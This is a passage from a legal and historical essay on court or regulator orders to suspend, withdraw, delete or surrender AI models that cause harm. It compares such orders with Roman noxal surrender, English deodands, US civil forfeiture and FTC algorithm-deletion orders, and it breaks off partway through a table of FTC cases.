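# Forfeiture and mandated decommissioning of AI models as a legal remedy for harm

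## What an order to withdraw, delete or surrender a model does

When an AI model has caused harm, a court or regulator could order the company behind it to stop running the model, destroy it, or hand it to someone else. Lawyers call these orders model deletion, algorithmic disgorgement, algorithmic destruction or recall. Deletion orders date from 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, told the consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms it had built from Facebook users' data. The wrong in that case was how the company got the data. Taking a model away because it harms people in use, even if its developer built it lawfully, is a newer and less settled idea.

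### What there is to take away

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number attached. During training, a computer runs large amounts of data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce errors in the outputs. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model responds to any input. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend 2025) describes the weights as the main asset that a developer (the firm that trains a model) gets for its training budget. It cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Anyone who obtains the weights and has computers big enough to run the model can largely reproduce what it does without paying for the training.

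"The model" in a court order is rarely a single file in one place. The weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy. A hundred billion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A late checkpoint behaves much like the finished model.

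Customers use a model in one of two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests over the internet. With downloadable weights, the developer publishes the files, and people run them on their own machines, alter them and share them. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but nobody can reliably recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

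Hosted access also means that the firm closest to the harm often has no model to delete. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to sort referral letters, and the model keeps putting urgent patients at the back of the queue. The hospital is the deployer, the firm that puts the model to use. It has an account, the instructions it wrote for the model, and its own records, but it doesn't have the model, so it couldn't carry out a court order to delete it. The hospital can stop using the model, but the model will go on serving everyone else. An order against the developer would reach the weights, but it would also take the model away from every other customer, including those with no complaint.

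### The range of orders

Five kinds of order are worth keeping apart, set out here roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Order | What the company must do | Who loses what | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stop running the model for a set time, or until it meets a condition | The company loses revenue, and users lose access, for that time | Yes, by switching the model back on |
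| Withdrawal | Stop offering or running the model, with no set end | The same, for as long as the order stands | Yes, while someone still holds the weights |
| Recall | Also retrieve or disable copies that customers hold | Customers lose their copies; the company bears the cost of retrieval and perhaps refunds | Partly; the company can send copies out again, but customers may have moved on |
| Deletion | Destroy the weights | The company loses the asset, and users lose the model for good | No; the company can only train another model |
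| Surrender | Hand the weights to a victim, the state or a custodian | The company loses the asset, and perhaps its trade secrets | Only if the recipient gives the weights back and keeps no copy |

In a recent example of a milder order, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic disputed the directive, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. The weights were left intact, so if the order was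 a mistake, users lost less than three weeks of access.

The cost of an order depends on how long it lasts as well as on its type. A hypothetical company whose model cost $100 million to train and earns $10 million a month would lose about $7 million from a three-week suspension and $120 million from a year's withdrawal. If it had to delete the weights but could keep its data and code, and needed six months to train a replacement, it would lose $100 million in training costs and $60 million in earnings. A sixteen-month withdrawal would cost the same $160 million, and the company would get back a model that newer ones had probably overtaken. The main difference is that deletion is permanent. A court that learns a year later that it misjudged the cause of the harm can lift a withdrawal but cannot restore deleted weights, and experts in later lawsuits cannot examine a deleted model.

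A deletion order takes the model away only from those it binds, though. Straub pointed out in Lawfare in 2023 that a company's foreign partners might hold the same model outside the reach of US authorities and could use it to compete with the company that had to give it up.

Surrender is the hardest of the five orders to rank by severity, because its effect depends on who receives the weights. If they go to a custodian who locks them away, the order is gentler than deletion, because a court can reverse it. If they go to a competitor or to the public, the company loses both the model and its exclusive hold on it, and the new holders get a model that still has whatever made it harmful. In *Radical Restorative Remedies for Digital Markets*, Gal and Petit (2020) considered temporary shutdowns and making companies share what their algorithms had learned as ways to restore competition, and called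 both untested. Unlike surrender, mandatory sharing lets a company keep its own copy, so it loses only its lead over competitors.

### Damages, fines and ordinary injunctions

The more familiar remedies target money or conduct. Damages go to the victim and usually depend on the victim's loss, while fines go to the state. After paying either, the company may keep running the model for as long as it finds that worthwhile. This is a large part of Wilf-Townsend's case for making deletion available as a remedy. A legislature could in principle set fines high enough that a company would rather delete its model than pay, but there is no particular reason to think that existing damages rules come near that level. If the law doesn't penalize continued use, the company will probably keep using the model.

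An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. An order to delete a model is arguably a kind of injunction, since it tells the company what to do from now on rather than making it pay for past harm. But an ordinary injunction leaves the model in existence and changes what the company does with it. A judge might forbid the developer of the hospital's model to offer it for sorting patients, or require human review of every decision, and could relax the order once the fault was fixed.

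*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, a 2026 article on models built from infringing material, suggests remedies short of destruction. One is a "head-start" injunction, which bars use of the model for as long as the developer would have needed to build it lawfully. If the shortcut saved nine months, the model stays off for nine months. Where a permanent ban would be excessive, a court might order a continuing royalty. The article reserves impoundment and destruction for exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement, or infringing material so deeply mixed into the model that nobody can remove it.

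### What a remedy is for

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes remedies law as the part of law that settles what the winner of a case gets. In its account, remedies aim to compensate the victim, prevent further harm, deter, take away wrongful gains, and condemn. Deleting a model serves some of these aims much better than others.

An order to withdraw, delete or surrender a model does not compensate the people the model harmed. Suppose a faulty model costs forty people $50,000 each. Deleting the model, even if it is worth $100 million, would pay them none of the $2 million they lost. If the model was the company's only source of income, the company may also no longer be able to pay $2 million in damages. A court that wants to compensate them has to award the money separately, and it would be wise to secure that money before the weights are deleted.

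Compensation already seems to be rare, and taking a system out of use, willingly or under orders, is not yet a normal response to harm. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI harms. In 51% of them, those responsible issued some communication about the incident. Only 6% mentioned compensation, and 4% ended with the company dropping the product or feature. These figures are rough, because a language model did most of the classifying (it matched human coders on 87% of actions) and because a repository built largely from news reports will miss private settlements. But Perez, who also used language models to code incidents, found no stop of any kind in about 80% of 1,213 cases.

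Deletion is most useful for preventing future harm. A model can keep doing harm after its developer has destroyed its training data. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of researchers who got ChatGPT to output more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. A model can also produce guesses about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation, even when that person's details were never in the data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a framework for cases about social media and chatbots, lists disgorgement under harm prevention, alongside safer default settings and bans on unsafe design features. Withdrawal prevents the same harm for as long as it lasts, but deletion also protects against a restart by the company, a thief, or whoever buys the company's assets if it fails.

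Deterrence depends on what companies expect to lose and whether they could have avoided the harm. Lemley and Casey note that the owners of a machine that causes harm have sometimes done nothing wrong, in which case punishing them may not teach anyone anything.

The fourth aim gave algorithmic disgorgement its name. In ordinary law, disgorgement makes a wrongdoer hand over the net profit from the wrong. According to the Restatement, an influential summary of American law that a federal appeals court quoted in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sripetch* (2025), the object is to remove that profit while avoiding a penalty as far as possible. The argument for extending disgorgement to models is that destroying the data alone lets the wrongdoer keep the profit. *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argues that a company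 allowed to keep the trained model has turned its violation into a permanent commercial asset, and that taking data unlawfully is rational whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the price of a licence.

That is a good argument against deleting only the data, but it does not make deletion a form of disgorgement. If unlawful data accounts for $3 million of a $100 million model's value, disgorgement takes $3 million, while deletion destroys the full $100 million and transfers nothing to anyone. Deletion resembles disgorgement even less when the complaint concerns harm in use, because the wrongful gain is then whatever the company earned from the harmful use, which may be a small part of the model's total earnings.

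Destroying a company's most valuable product certainly expresses condemnation, but the message can only be meant for the company and others like it. Condemnation makes most sense when the company behaved badly, but a model can do serious harm even when the company did not.

### Two grounds for deletion

Most early writing on model deletion treated it as one remedy. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, forthcoming in the U.C. Irvine Law Review, legal scholar Christina Lee argues that it is "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics" (quoted in Kaminski's 2025 review in Jotwell).

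Data-based deletion requires a company to delete a model because of the data used to train it. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures and, according to the FTC, misled them about whether they could prevent it. In 2021 the FTC ordered the company to delete the models it had developed with those pictures. The FTC did not have to show that the software had misidentified or harmed anyone.

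Use-based deletion is a remedy for what a model does. The FTC charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with using a biased face-recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals. The alleged wrong was the unfair use of the technology, not unlawful collection of data, as Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*. The case is an imperfect example because the 2024 order was worded like a data-based one. It required Rite Aid to delete customers' photos and videos, plus any models "derived in whole or in part therefrom". Read literally, that wording would not cover a recognition model that a supplier had trained on other people's faces, even if that model had made all the false matches.

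The two grounds require different proof. A data-based order requires evidence that unlawful data went into the model. Lee compares a use-based order to a product recall, which, as Kaminski reports, requires a pattern of hazardous defects but not bad intent or even wrongdoing. Recalls range from warning labels and small repairs to a halt in production and refunds, so on Lee's account deletion would be the most severe option, not the starting point.

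Unlawful training data and harm from a model's use also call for different remedies. A developer that used unlawful data can train again without it. But if a model harms people in use, a new model trained the same way on the same lawful data may cause the same harm, while a filter or a restriction on who may use the old one might have been enough.

Someone who has to decide on a use-based order, or judge one afterwards, faces roughly these questions:

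1. What happened when earlier legal systems took away the person, animal or object that had done the harm?
2. When have authorities already made companies delete models, and on what grounds?
3. Does any law give this court or regulator the power to take a model out of use because of the harm it does?
4. Would the threat of losing the model have made the company more careful?
5. Is the loss in proportion to the harm, counting what it costs people who did nothing wrong?
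6. Would a narrower order do the job?
7. Which copies, checkpoints and descendants of the model should the order cover?
8. Who carries the order out, and how can anyone tell that the model is gone?

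## What noxal surrender and deodands show about forfeiting the cause of harm

Roman, English and American courts have all taken people, animals or things from their owners because of harm, often when the owners were not to blame. Roman noxal surrender is the closest to an order to surrender a model, because the victim could become the owner of whoever or whatever had done the damage. In English deodand cases, juries charged the owner the value of the thing, and the money went to the Crown or a local lord. American governments seize the property and usually keep the proceeds.

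### Paying for a wrongdoer or handing him over

Roman law treated enslaved people as property, and nobody could take them to court. If an enslaved man stole from a neighbour or wrecked the neighbour's goods, the neighbour sued the master. The master could then either pay the damages or hand the man over to the victim, according to the second-century jurist Gaius (*Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, translated by Poste, 1904). Lawyers call the handover noxal surrender, after *noxa*, a Latin word for the wrongdoer. A father had the same choice when a son under his legal power did wrong.

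Gaius reasoned that a master or father should not lose more than the wrongdoer himself for a misdeed by his slave or son. The emperor Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook issued in 533, gives the same reason in *Book IV*. The choice therefore capped the master's or father's liability.

If an enslaved man worth 40 gold pieces does 100 worth of damage, his master can pay the 100 or give up the man and lose 40. A master who considers only money gives him up, so the victim receives a slave worth 40 and bears the remaining loss of 60. If the damage is 30, the master pays 30 and keeps the man. In general, for damage D and value V, the master loses the smaller of D and V, and the victim bears a loss of D − V when D exceeds V.

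Some victims recovered even less. *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932), a translation of Justinian's collection of earlier legal writing, includes the jurist Ulpian's rule for several victims suing over one slave. The first to win judgment got the slave, and the others could not enforce their judgments. If three people had each lost 100 and the slave was worth 40, one would get the slave, the other two would get nothing, and the master would lose only 40. Gaius let a master satisfy the judgment by handing over the slave's corpse, provided the slave had died a natural death.

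The cap did not help the slave himself. He became the victim's property permanently, although under the *Institutes* he could apply to a magistrate for his freedom if he raised enough money to compensate his new owner for the whole wrong. In the example, he would need 100, two and a half times his own price, while his old master had settled the same debt by giving up a slave worth 40. Justinian's compilers considered the practice cruel only when it affected free families. They wrote that surrendering sons and daughters had rightly gone out of use because nobody could bear it, but they kept the rule for slaves.

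### Liability that followed the wrongdoer

If the master sold the slave before the victim sued, the victim sued the buyer, and if the master freed him, the victim sued the freed man directly. Gaius stated the general rule that noxal actions follow the wrongdoer. This rule saved the victim from tracing former owners and presumably gave buyers a reason to ask what a slave had done.

The rule could also end a claim. A victim who bought the enslaved man who had robbed him could no longer sue, because he would have had to sue himself. Gaius reports that his own school thought the claim was gone for good even if the victim later sold the man, while the rival school thought the sale revived it. Justinian's *Institutes* adopted the view of Gaius's school.

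The jurists worked hard to stop owners from evading these rules. An owner who let a slave go to avoid a suit stayed liable as if he still had him. If an owner denied having the slave in his power, the victim could make him swear to it or sue him without giving him the option of surrendering the slave. An owner who falsely told the court that a dangerous animal wasn't his had to pay for all the damage. But a slave counted as "in his power" only if the owner could actually produce him, which excluded runaways and slaves who had gone abroad.

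If a master had lent a slave to someone else, the noxal action still lay against the master rather than the borrower, because the master could get the slave back. The hospital with the faulty triage model is in roughly the borrower's position. It only has the use of the model, which the developer supplies, so an action built on the Roman pattern would have to be brought against the developer.

Noxal liability followed a slave who was sold to his new master, a rule that depended on a person being in only one place at a time. After the sale, only the buyer had the slave. A developer that sells a model's weights can keep a copy, and so can anyone who copied them earlier. Whether liability should follow a transferred model therefore depends partly on which copies an order covers.

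### When the owner could have prevented the harm

An owner who knew what the slave was doing lost the cap. Ulpian held that if a slave killed someone with the owner's knowledge, the owner was liable for the full damages, as though he had done the killing himself. Knowledge here meant being able to stop the harm and not stopping it. In an example from the jurist Paul, a master who sees his slave injuring someone across a river keeps the cap because he can do nothing about it.

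A complicit owner remained liable even if he later got rid of the slave or the slave died. If one co-owner knew of the act and another didn't, the victim could sue the one who knew for the full amount, while the other could still avoid liability by surrendering the slave. In the example, an owner who knew would owe 100 instead of 40.

Jurists argued over how old this exception was. Celsus thought that even a complicit owner faced only a noxal action under the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code, and that a later statute on property damage had made such owners directly liable. The Hebrew Bible makes a similar distinction, with a harsher penalty. In a passage from Exodus quoted in Wilson's *Governing "Things"* (2024), the owner of an ox that gores someone to death goes free, but if the ox was known to gore and the owner had not kept it in, the owner is also put to death.

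Under Roman law, a master who knew of a slave's wrong and could have prevented it owed full damages, and could not cap his liability by surrendering the slave. This rule probably transfers to AI better than any other Roman rule, and it would leave developers with very little of the cap. Suppose a hospital's triage model delays one urgent patient in March, the developer hears about it in April, and the model delays thirty more patients by June. The developer might plead ignorance of the March case, but it could have prevented nearly all the later delays by switching the model off, so on Roman principles it would owe full damages for those. A developer that had published the model's weights would be more like a master who knew of the wrong but could not stop it, at least for harm done by copies it no longer controlled, though it did choose to publish.

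### Animals that acted against their nature

The Twelve Tables gave a similar action for damage by animals. The owner of a horse that kicked or an ox that gored could pay for the damage or surrender the animal. As with slaves, the action followed the animal to a new owner. Unlike a slave, the animal had to be alive when surrendered, and the claim ended if it died before the case was properly under way. If somebody else killed it after that point, the owner had to pay the damages or give the victim the right to sue the killer.

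The action applied only when the animal had behaved contrary to the nature of its species, so it covered a horse with a habit of kicking but not a bear. The jurists also looked for a human cause first. If a mule threw its load because the driver had overloaded it, the victim sued for the driver's negligence, and if a horse kicked because someone had hurt it, the victim sued that person. But the jurist Alfenus allowed an action against a mule's owner when the mule broke the leg of a groom whose horse had only sniffed at it.

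A separate edict covered savage animals and did not cap liability. It forbade people to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. Anyone who broke it paid double for damage to property, and whatever sum the judge thought fair for injury to a free person.

It's hard to say what would count as an AI model acting against its nature. Language models are known to make up facts sometimes, as when one invents a drug dose. On the Roman test, such a model looks more like the bear than the kicking horse. Surrender would then not apply, and the natural remedy would be a rule about where people may keep such things, with heavier liability for breaking it.

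### What writers on AI have taken from Rome

Scholars who apply Roman slave law to AI have mostly studied business debts. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, mention noxal liability only in passing and focus on the six actions that Roman magistrates created for people who had made contracts with slaves. If the master had authorised the dealings, as when he put a slave in charge of a ship or a shop, the other party could recover the whole debt from him. Otherwise, the other party could usually recover only up to the value of the *peculium*, a fund the master owned but the slave managed, plus any benefit the master had received.

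Heine and Quintavalla report that the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has considered a digital *peculium* for AI. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a fund of $200,000, and the agent runs up a bill of $500,000 with a supplier. If the company had authorised the agent to buy from that supplier, it would owe the full $500,000. Otherwise it would owe only the $200,000 in the fund. The technology lawyer Andrew Katz described a version of this years earlier in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. Katz proposed a public register showing who owned each software agent, how large its fund was and what claims might already be pending against it. Owners who registered would get limited liability, and those who didn't would be strictly liable for whatever their agents did.

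Katz would probably withhold the cap in cases of fraud and where an agent supplied dangerous goods that killed or injured someone. These are roughly the cases where a court might consider taking a model away, so even this favorable reading of Roman law gives developers little protection there.

Katz discusses surrender itself only in a footnote. He calls noxal surrender a blunt instrument, because the slave's value had nothing to do with the cost of the harm, and speculates that a person harmed by a robot might have the right to take it. A robot is at least a physical object with a resale price. Surrender suits model weights less well, as some invented figures show.

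Suppose a model does $50 million of damage to a group of small firms. The model is worth $20 million to its developer, who sells access to it. It is worth perhaps $500,000 to the victims, who have no computers to run it on and would have to find a buyer for a model with a known fault. If the developer could choose, as a Roman master could, between paying for the damage and surrendering the model, it would surrender the model. The developer would lose $20 million and the victims would gain only $500,000, which wastes $19.5 million. In practice the two sides would bargain, as Katz notes Roman masters and victims generally did. Any payment between $500,000 and $20 million would leave both sides better off than surrender.

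Now suppose the developer can keep a copy. Sharing the model costs it $3 million in lost sales, but it can stay in business. It will now pay at most $3 million to avoid surrender, down from $20 million. Most of the victims' bargaining power came from the developer's losing the model, and a court can assure them of that loss only if someone checks that the developer has kept no copies. If the model is dangerous, say because it gives competent help with making poisons, surrendering it to a victim also adds another holder who might misuse it or have it stolen, which is a reason to prefer a custodian.

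The cap also has a limited effect, because surrender is attractive only when the harm is larger than the value of the model, and most harms from a valuable model won't be. In the earlier example of forty people who each lost $50,000 to a model worth $100 million, a developer with the Roman option would pay the $2 million and keep the model running. Even when the harm is large enough, surrendering the model only transfers it to someone else.

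Heine and Quintavalla limit the comparison. Slaves were human beings who could think, feel and respond to incentives, and they could do far more than current AI systems can on their own. Roman liability also required proof that the slave was at fault, which is hard to apply to software. Heine and Quintavalla conclude only that Roman law gradually developed several coexisting remedies to suit different kinds of business. That seems right, and for addressing harm the *peculium* looks more useful than surrender. It is a fund set aside in advance that pays victims in money, and they can find out beforehand how much it holds.

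### Deodands

In England, when someone died suddenly, the coroner summoned a jury. If the jurors decided that an animal or object had caused the death, they declared it a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", and put a value on it. The Crown was supposed to take the deodand, sell it and spend the money on a pious purpose, but the owner generally paid the appraised value instead. If the owner couldn't pay, the township had to. By the later thirteenth century, coroners had recorded many horses, carts, boats, vats and trees as deodands.

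An owner who paid the deodand kept the object that had killed someone and could put it back into use within days. The payment worked like a one-off tax on owning such an object. The amount depended on the object's value, regardless of the owner's carelessness or the number of deaths, so an owner would owe £5 if a £5 cart killed two people and £50 if a £50 wagon killed one.

Juries also had to decide how much of the object to value. Lawyers asked what had "moved" to the death. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s became the standard account of English law, explained that if a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a standing cart, only the wheel was a deodand. If the cart ran him over, the deodand was the whole cart and its load, since their weight had pressed the wheel down. If the wheel was worth 5 shillings, the cart £5 including its wheels, and the grain aboard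 £3, the deodand would be worth 5 shillings in the first case and £8 in the second.

If a small child died after falling from a stationary cart, there was no deodand. Blackstone suspected a religious reason, because the money had once paid for masses for the dead person's soul, and people assumed that a young child had no sins to atone for. Wilson cites the medieval jurist Bracton, who distinguished between a tree that falls on a man and a man who is thrown against a tree, and a later scholar who found that courts of Bracton's time ignored the distinction.

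A court that wants to forfeit "the AI system" faces much the same choice as the jurors with the cart. Suppose the hospital's triage system consists of a $100 million model, $300,000 of sorting software, and written instructions that cost $20,000 to prepare. If the fault lies in the instructions, which had the model rank patients by how long their appointments would take, the narrow rule covers only the instructions, worth $20,000. The rule for moving carts covers everything that was running at the time, worth $100.32 million. Blackstone justified the wider rule by saying that the load made the wound worse. That is at least a causal test, and it would spare a model that had only followed the instructions.

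Deodands faded after the Middle Ages. The Crown had sold the right to collect them in most places to lords, towns and corporations, so royal officials had little reason to care about them. Some historians think the practice died out in the eighteenth century. Others think juries went on declaring deodands but set nominal values, such as a shilling for a horse, to satisfy the formal requirement. On either account, juries had stopped using deodands to impose significant losses.

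### Whether taking the thing is just revenge

Wilson traces the FTC's model deletion orders back to deodands and animal trials, and thinks a desire to punish connects all three. In older examples, French judges had a pig hanged in 1494 for killing a baby, and the Persian king Xerxes had the sea whipped after a storm destroyed his bridge. Wilson also cites experiments by Geoffrey Goodwin and Adam Benforado, in which people preferred to punish a shark that had killed someone over an identical shark that hadn't. They were also more willing to cause a shark pain if it had killed a ten-year-old girl than if it had killed a paedophile. In another experiment, people wanted to punish AI systems even though they believed the punishment wouldn't work.

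These findings give judges good reason to be suspicious of public demands to "kill" a model. They are weaker evidence about why legal institutions took things away. Roman jurists said that an animal can't commit a wrong because it cannot reason, but they still gave victims a legal action. In *No box for robot*, which is about driverless cars, Mixon (2026) makes a related point about the court in ancient Athens that tried stones and other objects. The court sat only when nobody could find a human culprit, and its remedy was to throw the object out of the territory. Mixon thinks the Athenians tried objects because they had to respond to a death and had nobody else to put on trial.

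The FTC's orders fit Wilson's account least well. In the Everalbum case, the complaint was about the company's conduct, so nobody had to believe that the software was guilty, and the order applied to the company's assets. Wilson's criticism applies more to use-based deletion, because the complaint is about what the model did, and people can easily go from thinking "this model is dangerous" to thinking "this model deserves it".

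### The railways and the Acts of 1846

The rapid spread of railways in the 1830s brought the deodand back, as deaths on the lines turned the public against companies that seemed not to care. English law gave the families of the dead nothing, because a court had held in *Baker v. Bolton* (1808) that relatives could not sue for the loss a death caused them. An injured passenger could sue, so a company might owe more for a broken leg than for a death. According to Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, the MP William Ewart called this an anomaly on 21 February 1842 and asked whether the government meant to change it or the law of deodands. The Attorney-General replied that he knew of no such plan.

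Ewart was speaking two months after a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting on Christmas Eve 1841, killing eight passengers. The coroner's jury put a deodand of £1,000 on the train (another account gives £1,100, counting the engine and trucks together). The law would have given none of this money to the families. A Board of Trade inspector then cleared the company of blame, and the company got the deodand quashed on appeal on technical grounds.

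Juries like the one at Sonning were using an old power to fill a gap in the law. Introducing the bill to abolish deodands, the Whig peer Lord Campbell said that newspapers reported new ones almost weekly (Hansard, 24 February 1845). The power suited this purpose badly because the value of a locomotive didn't measure how careless a company had been. Even when a jury got the amount about right, the money went to the wrong people. Campbell complained in the Lords that relatives got no compensation however negligent the killing, and that any money went to the Crown or to the lord of the manor (Hansard, 24 April 1846).

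Campbell responded with two bills, one to abolish deodands and one to let families sue. Lord Lyttelton had explained the second on 21 April 1845, as Hansard records. A passenger who recovered from an injury could claim damages, but if he died, his claim ended. The bill would give his family the claim he would have had. Lyttelton added that France already had such a law and that juries would soon learn to set a monetary value on a life.

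Lord Denman wanted to abolish deodands, but he also gave the best argument for keeping them. In Hansard for 7 May 1846, he called them a remnant of a "barbarous and absurd law", but also the only protection people then had against reckless killing. He therefore thought that abolishing them was a strong reason to pass the bill compensating families as well. Parliament did more or less what he wanted, and Hansard for 11 August 1846 shows both bills passing the Commons that day. UK Parliament's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)* called the old law "unreasonable and inconvenient" and ended it from September 1. UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* became law on August 26 and made whoever wrongfully caused a death liable to the family for damages.

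Lord Ellenborough wanted to cut the bill abolishing deodands down to a single ground of forfeiture. Campbell replied that this would not be enough, because goods that had caused a death could be forfeited even where there was no deodand (Hansard, 17 March 1845). The final act names both grounds.

Mixon describes the result as a bargain in which the law targeted the company behind the object instead of the object itself. The railways had reason to welcome it because juries could no longer put ruinous values on their engines. In Hansard for 21 August 1846, Campbell still predicted that juries would award large sums under the new act against railways that saved money on equipment or hired incompetent staff. He rated the bill as the most important since the repeal of the Corn Laws. Campbell and Denman were both making predictions about a bill they were promoting.

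The new act also left gaps. Only spouses, parents, children, grandparents and grandchildren could benefit, according to an article in one of Charles Dickens's magazines (available at Dickens Journals Online). A niece who depended entirely on her uncle got nothing, however reckless the railway had been. The family also had to prove that the company could have prevented the accident. Sonning would have been a difficult case because the inspector had cleared the company, so the eight families might have received as little under the new act as they did under the old law.

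Denman's argument is the most serious one to weigh when considering a use-based deletion order. If victims of AI have no workable claim for damages, perhaps because they can't prove how the model went wrong, the threat of losing the model may be the only thing that makes a developer careful, and ruling it out before a better remedy exists would be a mistake. But England responded to the same situation by giving victims' families a right to sue, and hardly anyone missed the deodand after that.

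### American civil forfeiture

The United States never really adopted deodands, but its courts have often taken property from people who did nothing wrong. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, which is why American case names include cars, ships and sums of cash. The government doesn't need to convict the owner.

*The Palmyra* (1827) settled whether forfeiture under a federal statute required a criminal conviction. An American warship had captured a privateer sailing under a Spanish commission, and the government wanted to keep the ship for piracy. The owner's side argued that the ship could not be forfeited until a court had convicted somebody. Justice Joseph Story rejected this argument for forfeitures that Congress had created by statute. He wrote that the law in these cases attached the offence mainly to the thing, so the case against the ship could go ahead whether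 or not anyone ever stood trial.

This was convenient for a government dealing with ships whose owners lived abroad, but harder to defend when the owner was nearby and plainly innocent. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), a company had leased a yacht to two people in Puerto Rico, and the authorities found marijuana on board. The company knew nothing about it and still lost the yacht. The Supreme Court reasoned that the risk of forfeiture might make owners more careful about whom they lent things to. It left open a possible exception for an owner who knew nothing of the misuse and had done everything one could reasonably expect to prevent it.

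In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution did not entitle an innocent co-owner to compensation for a forfeited car. John Bennis had used the car for sex with a prostitute, and Michigan took it as a public nuisance. His wife, Tina Bennis, owned half of the car, which the couple had bought for $600, and did not know what he was doing.

Congress changed the federal rule in the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000. An owner can now keep property by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that she didn't know about the illegal use, or that once she found out she did all that could reasonably be expected to stop it. Someone who acquired the property after the illegal use must have paid for it in good faith, with no reason to suspect it could be forfeited. The act would not have saved Tina Bennis's car, because it doesn't govern forfeitures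 under state law. It also excludes federal forfeitures under the customs and tax laws. The constitutional ban on excessive fines separately limits the size of the loss.

The 2000 defence looks very similar to the Roman rule for owners who could not have stopped the harm, except that the Roman owner still lost the slave. In a case about an AI model, a cloud company that had rented machines to the developer could, for example, use the defence to get them back. But the defence protects only people with an ownership interest in the property, and in most AI cases the innocent people with the most to lose are customers. A clinic that has built its appointment system on a hosted model owns no part of the weights, so it could not use the defence.

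### Whether civil forfeiture comes from deodands

American judges have often traced civil forfeiture to the deodand. The opinion in *Calero-Toledo* begins its history with deodands and the goring ox. In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes had already connected the old idea of the guilty thing with the treatment of ships. On this account, modern forfeiture survives from a time when people believed objects could be guilty.

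The case against this is strong, and some of the evidence comes from the same opinions. In *Calero-Toledo*, the Court conceded that deodands never became part of the American common law. Story, in *The Palmyra*, looked to the English revenue courts, which had long taken ships and cargoes for breaches of customs and navigation statutes. A deodand required a death but no crime, and the owner could usually keep the thing by paying its value. Customs forfeiture instead required a breach of a statute, and the government took the ship. In a statement in *Leonard v. Texas* (2017), Justice Clarence Thomas attributed the early American cases to the practical problem that owners were often overseas, beyond the reach of American courts.

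The customs explanation seems the better one. If forfeiture came from the deodand, a court might claim a general power to take away things that cause harm. But if it came from customs law, the power extends only as far as a legislature has written it, and a judge would need a statute that allows a model to be forfeited for what it did. Thomas's point does have a parallel in AI cases. When the developer is abroad, has dissolved or is anonymous, the copy on a server within the court's reach may be the only thing the court can act against.

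### The same loss under each rule

Suppose something worth 40 to its owner, and to any buyer, causes harm valued at 100. Suppose also that the harm is a death where the English rules require a death, and a crime where the American rules require a crime.

| Rule | Victim or family receives | Owner loses | State receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noxal surrender, owner couldn't have prevented the harm | 40 | 40 | 0 |
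| Roman law, owner could have prevented it | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Deodand at full value | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Fatal Accidents Act, company at fault | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fatal Accidents Act, company not at fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US civil forfeiture, no innocent-owner defence | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| US civil forfeiture, defence succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion of a model worth 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The forfeiture rows slightly understate what victims may receive, because the American government can choose to pass forfeited money on to them. The deodand row assumes that the jury didn't value the object at a token sum such as a shilling. Victims recover in full only where the owner was at fault and the law lets them sue for money. Deletion is the only rule in the table under which nobody receives what the owner loses, so it has to be justified by the further harm it prevents.

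Most of the older institutions were poor at preventing the same person or object from causing harm again. The surrendered slave passed to the victim, the cart went back on the road, and governments commonly sold what they seized. The closest precedent for a deletion order is probably the rule in Exodus for an ox that killed someone. The people stoned the ox, and the owner could not eat the meat.

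## Orders to delete models built on unlawful data

Nearly all modern deletion orders have been issued because a model was built on unlawful data. The FTC made at least ten such orders between November 2019 and January 2025. Before that, it had left models alone even in similar cases. In September 2019, it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Wilf-Townsend recounts that Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google would keep a prediction algorithm that the data had made more valuable.

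The table sets out six of the orders.

| Company and date of order | Alleged wrong | Models covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | Harvested Facebook users' data after telling them it collected nothing that identified them | "Algorithms or equations" that came from the data, in whole or in part | 10 days |
| Everalbum, May 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Models developed in whole or in part from users' biometric data | 90 days |
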